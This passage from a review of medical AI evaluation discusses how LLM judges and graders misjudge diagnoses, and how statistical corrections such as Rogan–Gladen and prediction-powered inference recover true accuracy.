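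A general practitioner would normally look things up and refer such a patient to a specialist. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* criticises the comparison for this reason, noting that the physicians also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult. Nori and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask whether a model with knowledge of every specialty should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team.

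### The version published in *Science*

The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the conference cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalists who could use reference materials (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026). Physicians without references got 22% right (박, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026). On a separate set of emergency admissions, MAI-DxO reached 80% and physicians 47%.

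Access to textbooks and the internet narrowed the gap on the conference cases from 61 points to 47. This answers part of the earlier criticism, but the comparison still did not include specialists or teams. The 83% also covers more than the hidden cases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*, the web page for the test, that published results combine the validation and test sets.

Another criticism is that the language model matters more than the system built around it. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and that much of the improvement came from stronger models. In the preprint, replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised accuracy by 29 points, while adding MAI-DxO without a budget to o3 raised it by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. MAI-DxO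 helped weaker models more and reduced the cost of using o3 by 40%.

Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the system's gains were limited in emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that none of these results show whether patients would be better off. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study there.

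### A jury of three models

A single model used as a judge has its own biases, and combining several models can even them out. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) tested a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on 300 cases from South African public hospitals. The cases have never been public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

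Panels of two specialists first agreed on a reference diagnosis for each case. They then scored 330 diagnoses, 300 from language models and 30 from the doctors who had treated the patients. They gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for the main diagnosis, the differential, the reasoning and the risk to the patient, but could not score the treating doctors' reasoning because it was unavailable. The three jury models scored the same 330 diagnoses, using the panels' diagnoses and reasoning as the reference, and the researchers averaged the models' scores. A second set of expert panels re-scored 30 of the language models' diagnoses to show how much experts differ.

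The jury's models were stricter than the first panels. Their average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.3, compared with 3.0 to 3.7 for the experts, and they rarely gave a 5. They matched the first panel's score exactly 20–32% of the time, compared with 30–37% for the second panels.

The jury's scores had a higher Spearman correlation with the first panels' scores than the second panels' scores did, though some of the differences may be due to chance. The jury tended to agree with the first panels about which answers were better but gave them all lower marks, while the second panels' marks were sometimes higher than the first panels' and sometimes lower.

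Rouillard and colleagues corrected the strictness with isotonic regression. If x is the jury's score for an answer and y is the panel's, the method finds the function f that minimises

Σ (y − f(x))²,

provided that f never falls as x rises. Suppose the jury gives three answers 2.0, 2.3 and 3.3, and the panel gives them 3, 2 and 4. The first two are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. The corrected scores are 2.5, 2.5 and 4, all higher than the jury's originals.

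After this correction, the jury matched or outperformed the second panels on every measure. It also ranked the models and doctors that made the diagnoses in nearly the same order as the first panels. But the comparison favors the jury, because the researchers adjusted its scores to fit the first panels and then measured its agreement with those same panels. They did not adjust the second panels' scores, and 30 diagnoses would have been too few for a reliable adjustment.

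Correcting the jury's scores also cannot separate answers that the jury scored equally, even if one is harmless and the other dangerous.

### Do judges make the same mistakes?

The researchers checked separately for dangerous errors. They counted a severe error when the first panel considered a diagnosis risky for the patient and another grader rated it at least three points safer on the five-point scale. The published rates correspond to these counts.

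| Grader | Severe errors | Risky diagnoses graded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 | 95 | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 95 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 95 | 7.4% |
| Jury average | 4 | 95 | 4.2% |
| Second expert panels | 2 | 12 | 16.7% |

Rouillard and colleagues estimate a 96% probability that the jury's true error rate is lower than the second expert panels' rate. But the panels' rate is probably based on only two errors, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

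The jury did no better than its best member because the models often made the same errors. At least one model made a severe error on eight of the 95 diagnoses, and at least two did on five of those eight. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of diagnoses with severe errors from two or more models would have been less than one.

Some of these errors came from the information the models received rather than their judgement. In one case, the panel considered a treatment risky because the patient was young, but the jury was not told the patient's age, so adding more judges would not help. In another, the panel marked an answer down for leaving out tuberculosis, although the answer included it, so the jury may have been right.

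Judges might also favour answers from their own model or company. A model may give an answer a higher score because it matches the model's own style or the diagnosis it would have given. Rouillard and colleagues found that the jury models scored answers from their own company neither higher nor lower than others. It probably helped that the judges could compare each answer with a panel's diagnosis instead of having to diagnose the patient themselves. A judge that grades without a reference may behave differently.

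Even an impartial judge can make the same mistake as the model it grades. If o3 wrongly treats two diseases as the same, it may give one as its answer and later accept it as a match for the other. SDBench is open to this problem because o3 both grades the answers and runs inside the main version of MAI-DxO. The physicians' check found little sign of it, since the judge had wrongly accepted at most one of the AI system's 56 answers. A sample of that size could still miss a false acceptance rate of a few per cent.

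Agreement between two judges is a weaker check than a physician's review, because shared mistakes count as agreement. *EarlyDx* used both. The judge's grades matched a second judge's on 89.7% of the answers and a manual review's on 94%. But if the judge erred in the same direction on all of the remaining 6%, the measured accuracy would still be off by 6 points.

### Does high agreement make clinicians unnecessary?

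A kappa does not show which way a judge's errors go, so two judges with similar kappas can err in opposite directions. The o3 judge in SDBench had a kappa of 0.70 on the AI system's answers and was slightly too strict. In the study by Lasik and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a kappa of 0.649 and overstated accuracy by nearly 7 points.

Whether a model grades more strictly or more leniently than physicians can also depend on the cases. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Claude gave lower scores than physicians did on the journal conferences and higher scores on emergency cases. Correcting a judge's strictness based on one set of cases could therefore make its grades worse on another.

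Unfamiliar cases are a particular problem for a judge model, because it also learned its medicine from training text. A judge could agree with physicians on 95% of answers about pneumonia, appendicitis and heart attacks, and still fail to recognize that two obscure names refer to the same inherited disease, or that two similar names refer to different ones. Its training text may also predate a change of name. In 2023, specialist societies replaced the name "non-alcoholic fatty liver disease" with "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease", and a judge with an earlier knowledge cutoff might reject the new name as a different diagnosis.

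The physicians' check is also limited because it covers only difficult cases. As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, SDBench has no patients who turn out to be healthy or to have a harmless complaint, so the check provides no evidence of how the judge would grade a model that diagnoses cancer in a patient with a passing virus.

Language and setting can lower agreement too. Rouillard and colleagues cite an assessment in Rwanda in which even the best model judges matched experts on only four of 11 criteria. The judges did worse on text in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and missed demographic biases that local doctors noticed.

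For these reasons, a check of the grading model should use cases like those in the test, with enough rare diseases and wrong answers to measure its errors on each. Researchers should report false acceptances and false rejections separately.

Physicians would still have to supply or check the reference diagnoses, as the expert panels did for the South African cases. A good judge can do most of the repetitive work of comparing answers. The experts' scores for 330 diagnoses were enough to check and adjust the jury, which then graded another 3,034 answers from newer models without the experts.

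Rouillard and colleagues also suggest using the jury's scores to find answers at high risk of error and sending only those to experts. Experts would not see errors that the models shared, as with the selective review by Ye and colleagues. Sending them a random sample of the other answers as well would help estimate how often such errors are missed.

The results of such a check apply only to the judge model and instructions tested. In the jury study, Gemini 2.5 Pro made more than twice as many severe errors as o3 with the same prompt, so changing the judge can change the grades even if the answers stay the same. An update to a commercial judge model can also change the grades, so scores from different years may differ even if the tested models are equally accurate.

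Nori and colleagues make the judge part of a fixed configuration in the published SDBench code, which helps different teams grade the same way until a company withdraws the judge model. Researchers can prepare for this by keeping a set of answers graded by physicians, testing each new judge on it, and regrading older models' answers with the new judge before comparing them with new ones.

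## How do grading errors change accuracy, rankings and the out-of-distribution gap?

Once researchers have counted a grader's mistakes on a sample of answers, they can calculate how those mistakes change measured accuracy. Let A be a model's true accuracy, s the share of its correct answers that the grader accepts, and p the share of its wrong answers that the grader rejects. A share A of all answers is correct, and the grader accepts a fraction s of these. The remaining share, 1 − A, is wrong, and the grader mistakenly accepts a fraction 1 − p of these. Adding the two gives

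measured accuracy = A × s + (1 − A) × (1 − p).

For medical tests, doctors call s the sensitivity and p the specificity.

For a given grader, false rejections and false acceptances cancel out at only one level of true accuracy, (1 − p) / (2 − s − p), where s is the share of correct answers it accepts and p is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The grader overstates accuracy below that level and understates it above, so weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with s = 0.9 and p = 0.7, whose errors cancel at 75%. The disagreements that Lasik and colleagues found between their judge and the experts imply an s of about 0.85 and a p of about 0.84, so its errors would cancel at about 51%.

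If s and p are the same for two sets of cases, subtracting one measured accuracy from the other gives

measured difference = (s + p − 1) × true difference.

In a hypothetical example, a model's true accuracy is 80% on familiar cases and 50% on unfamiliar ones. The judge with s = 0.9 and p = 0.7 would report 78% and 60%, so the measured loss would be 18 points instead of 30. A grader whose error rates are the same on both sets can make a loss look smaller, but it can't produce one when true accuracy is unchanged.

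Grading a list lowers p, because each wrong entry gives the grader another chance to accept a wrong answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a grader accepts 2% of wrong diagnoses. If its errors are independent, it will accept at least one entry in 18% of ten-item lists that contain no right answer. So p is 0.98 for top-1 accuracy and 0.82 for top-10.

### False gaps and reversed rankings

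A grader can create a gap if its error rates differ between familiar and unfamiliar cases. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Cases | True accuracy | s | p | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 60% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 57.8% |
| Rare diseases, many false rejections | 60% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 42.8% |
| Rare diseases, many false acceptances | 45% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 56.5% |

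In the second row, the model diagnoses rare diseases as well as common ones, but the grader lacks many of the rare diseases' alternative names, which creates a false gap of 15 points. In the third row, the model is actually 15 points worse on rare diseases, but a judge that confuses similar names accepts a quarter of the wrong answers, which hides almost all of the gap.

RareDxR1's top-1 accuracy fell from 69.2% on the most frequent diseases to 28.9% on unseen ones. By the same formula, a grader that never accepted wrong answers could produce this whole difference only if it accepted correct answers less than half as often for the unseen diseases. That would require a very poor synonym list, but a smaller weakness could explain part of the fall.

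Label errors can also distort measured accuracy on other medical benchmarks. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites a finding that standard chest X-ray datasets have the most label errors for the oldest patients, so a model can appear less accurate for this group even if it is not.

Rankings can change when s differs between models, for example because one model uses more abbreviations. Suppose p = 1. A model with a true accuracy of 70% and an s of 0.75 scores 52.5%, while a model with a true accuracy of 65% and an s of 0.90 scores 58.5% and appears better. If the second model's s stayed at 0.90, the first would score lower whenever its own s was below about 0.84.

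### Wrong labels for rare diseases

Errors in the reference diagnoses can do the most damage when a disease is rare. In radiology, hospitals increasingly use language models to label which patients have a disease from radiologists' reports, and then test diagnostic programs against those labels. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated errors in such labels in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, using 10,000 artificial cases and varying how common the disease was and how often the labels were wrong.

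When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels had a specificity of 90%, a perfect diagnostic program appeared to have a sensitivity of only about 53%. Of the 10,000 patients, 1,000 have the disease and the program finds all of them. The labelling model also labels 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill. The program correctly calls these 900 healthy, so it appears to find only 1,000 of 1,900 cases. The study's abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but its results section and the arithmetic support 90%. With a specificity of 95%, the apparent sensitivity would be 69% (1,000 of 1,450).

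The distortion is greater for rarer diseases. When 30% of patients had the disease, the perfect program's apparent sensitivity was at least 79.4% at every label error rate tested. If only 1% had it, by the same arithmetic, a label specificity of 99% would halve the program's apparent sensitivity.

Tests of free-text diagnosis that select their rare cases automatically from hospital records can show a false gap in accuracy between rare and common diseases. Suppose a search of 10,000 records finds all 100 patients with a rare disease but wrongly includes 1% of the others, which adds 99. About half the "rare" cases would have the wrong reference diagnosis, and a model that diagnosed every patient correctly would score about 50%. The same error rate would have little effect on a test set for a common disease. Having clinicians confirm the reference diagnosis of every selected case would remove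 this source of a false gap.

Chavoshi and colleagues assumed that the diagnostic program and the labelling model err independently. If the two tend to make the same errors, the program's measured performance could be too high.

### Working back to true accuracy

Epidemiologists faced the same problem long before language models. The share of people who test positive for a disease is not the share who have it, because tests make mistakes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Applied to grading, it rearranges the formula for measured accuracy:

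A = (measured accuracy + p − 1) / (s + p − 1).

For the rare diseases in the invented example with many false rejections, this gives (0.428 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.408 / 0.68 = 0.60, the true accuracy.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction on a matching task much like grading diagnoses. An automatic judge decided which of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs (s = 0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (p = 0.968). The researchers applied these values to the whole set and acknowledged that this assumes the judge's error rates were the same throughout.

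The correction requires s + p to be greater than 1, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as the judge doing better than random guessing. If s + p equals 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its grades contain no information about accuracy. If s + p is only slightly greater than 1, the correction magnifies small errors in measured accuracy. The error counts in *ClinicalBench* imply an s + p − 1 of about 0.24 for its keyword grader, so a 1-point error in measured accuracy would become an error of about 4 points in the corrected figure.

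The corrected accuracy can also be impossible, either below 0% or above 100%. According to the documentation of software from the Bristol Vaccine Centre, the method breaks down when the uncorrected rate is below 1 − p or above s. For example, with s = 0.70 and p = 0.98, a measured accuracy of 72% would be corrected to 103%. An impossible result usually means the estimates of s and p are wrong, often because they come from too few answers.

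Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors can fail. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity came from only three items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge found no defects in a set of conversations where human reviewers had confirmed 23. The correction could not recover them because it had no detections to scale up.

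### When models share a correction

Estimating s and p once and using them for every model saves clinicians a lot of work, but it can make a comparison worse if the grader's error rates differ between models. In the invented example with the reversed ranking, using an average s of 0.825 for both models would give corrected accuracies of 63.6% and 70.9%. The better model would still rank lower, and its apparent deficit would grow from 6 to 7.3 percentage points.

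If researchers measured s and p on common diseases and used the same correction for rare ones, the false 15-point gap in the table would grow to 16 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion with real answers. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with an answer key, so their true accuracy is known. Other language models graded the answers. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's accuracy relative to Qwen's was as follows:

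| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen with shared s and p | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen with separate s and p | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge's s + p − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so its grades of Gemma's answers were little better than guesses. A shared correction divides the uncorrected difference by a single value of s + p − 1, which makes the difference larger but cannot correct its sign. With Qwen's value, −12.7 becomes about −33.

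The interval for the shared correction excludes zero, so a researcher who saw only that result would be confident that Qwen was better. Separate corrections avoid this false confidence, but their interval is too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends checking s + p − 1 for each model before sharing a correction, but a shared correction can still be wrong when the models pass this check. In mathematics, the judge's error rates for the two models were similar enough to pass, and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

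Correcting each model separately can work well with a better judge. Lee and colleagues used an LLM judge to estimate how often six models won on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then corrected the estimates using human votes on a tenth of each model's comparisons, which reduced the average error for all six.

### Regrading a random sample

A simpler method is to have clinicians regrade some of the answers and add the grader's net error to the measured accuracy. In an invented example, a keyword program grades 1,000 answers and accepts 430, so measured accuracy is 43%. Clinicians regrade a random 200 and find 36 false rejections and 2 false acceptances. The program accepted 34 too few, which is 17% of the 200. Adding 17 points to 43% gives an estimated accuracy of 60%.

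The uncertainty can be calculated by scoring each regraded answer +1 for a false rejection, −1 for a false acceptance and 0 if the program was right. These scores have a mean of 0.17 and a variance of 38/200 − 0.17² = 0.161. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.161/200), or about 5.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 54% and 66%, far above the program's 43%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. With N machine-graded answers and n answers that people have also graded, the estimate is

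A = (mean machine grade of the N answers) − (mean of machine grade minus human grade for the n answers),

where a grade is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the grader's errors / n + variance of the machine grades / N).

The 5.6 points come from the first term. The second term matters when researchers want to generalise from the tested answers to all similar ones, and would add less than a point here. Survey statisticians already knew the method for estimating an average as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

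The method does not require an accurate grader, because poor grades only widen the interval. A later version, PPI++, also adjusts the weight of the machine grades. If they are nearly useless, it relies almost entirely on the human grades. The next table compares ways of using 200 clinicians' grades in the invented example. Each gives an estimate of 60%, but the margins of error differ.

| Use of the clinicians' grades | 95% margin of error, in points |
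|---|---|
| Estimate s and p, then apply Rogan–Gladen | 7.6 |
| Ignore the program and use only the clinicians' grades | 6.8 |
| Add the program's net error to its score | 5.6 |
| Do the same with the PPI++ weight | 5.1 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the program. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected result more precise than human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

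Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the regraded answers come from a different test. Suppose the clinicians had regraded answers from an older, easier test on which the model's true accuracy was 80%, and the program had the same s and p there. The program would have falsely rejected more answers because more were correct. Its net error would be 23.5 points, and adding that to 43% would give 66.5% instead of 60%. Lee and colleagues showed that prediction-powered inference has this bias and that Rogan–Gladen doesn't, provided that s and p stay the same. That assumption is doubtful for unfamiliar diagnoses, so regrading a random sample of the answers being tested is safer.

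Fiedler also tried PPI++ on the biology questions, with separate human grades for each model. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Even the better method can be far off when the judge is very poor.

All these corrections treat the clinicians' grades as the truth, so a different panel could produce a different corrected accuracy.

### How to use scarce clinician time

Researchers can correct a model's overall accuracy using a single sample from all the answers, but that sample may include too few rare diseases to show whether the grader's error rates differ for them. To compare models or case types, researchers need a sample from each. If they split 200 regraded answers evenly across two models and two case types, each group has only 50. With error rates like those in the invented example, the margin of error is about 11 points for each group and about 16 points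 for the difference between two groups, which is too wide to detect a false gap of 15 points.

Reducing the margin to 5.6 points in every group would require regrading 800 answers. At half a minute each, this would take less than seven hours, which many research teams could manage. Regrading both models' answers to the same cases also helps, because a clinician then has to look up an unfamiliar disease only once, and an unusually difficult case affects both models.

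Clinicians can also focus on regrading the answers that the program is more likely to have misgraded. In the invented sample, the program was wrong about 36 of the 114 answers it rejected but only 2 of the 86 it accepted. Regrading 160 rejected and 40 accepted answers would reduce the overall margin from 5.6 points to about 4.6. The researchers must then apply each group's error rate separately. About 32% of the 570 rejected answers were correct (180), and about 2% of the 430 accepted ones were wrong (10), so the estimate is still 60%.

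Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that researchers choose the sampling plan before seeing results. Changing the plan later, for example by regrading more answers from whichever model seems to be losing, can bias the estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method that allows such changes when people compare pairs of models.

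Clinicians should give their own grade before seeing the automatic one. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases the labels towards that verdict. A small net error also isn't enough to show that a judge grades individual answers accurately. The judge in this study made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but these partly cancelled, so the overall rate changed by only 4 points. Such errors may not cancel on another set of cases.

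Another approach is to let the automatic grader handle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to people. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on students' short answers to science questions. The model Qwen 2.5-72B graded each answer ten times, and the researchers kept the grade only if enough of the ten agreed, raising the required agreement in steps from 55% to 95%.

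| Grades available | Required agreement | Answers graded automatically | Accuracy of those grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | Lowest | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Correct or incorrect | Highest | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | Lowest | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories | Highest | 54.0% | 64.1% |

The gain in accuracy was small. For the two-grade version, these figures imply that the model was right on only about 52% of the additional answers it passed to people, so disagreement between runs did identify answers on which it was almost guessing. But passing these answers to people removed only about a quarter of the model's errors. Its runs largely agreed on the rest, so repeating the grading did not reveal them. In the five-category version, people would have had to grade nearly half the answers.

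Replacing words with synonyms reduced the model's accuracy more than typing errors or paraphrasing did. This suggests it might reject correct diagnoses when a disease has several names. However, some substitutions changed the meaning of the answer, so not every rejection was a mistake. Newer models may do better.

Other researchers use different signs of uncertainty. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate program on past human scores to predict when a particular judge's score will be close to an expert's. *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) uses a model's confidence to decide which radiology reports the model can label without a person.

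It is better for clinicians to grade all the uncertain answers and a random sample of the confident ones than to grade only the uncertain ones. The automatic grader makes more mistakes on uncertain answers, so clinicians' grades of those answers alone can't be used to correct its grades of confident answers. The clinicians' grades replace the automatic grades of the uncertain answers, and the random sample is used to correct the automatic grades of the confident ones.

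Researchers can also publish every answer with its reference diagnosis, case type and grade. Others could then correct the results by regrading the answers, or by calculating s and p separately for rare diseases, without running the models again. Publication risks contamination, but researchers could keep some of the cases private for later tests.
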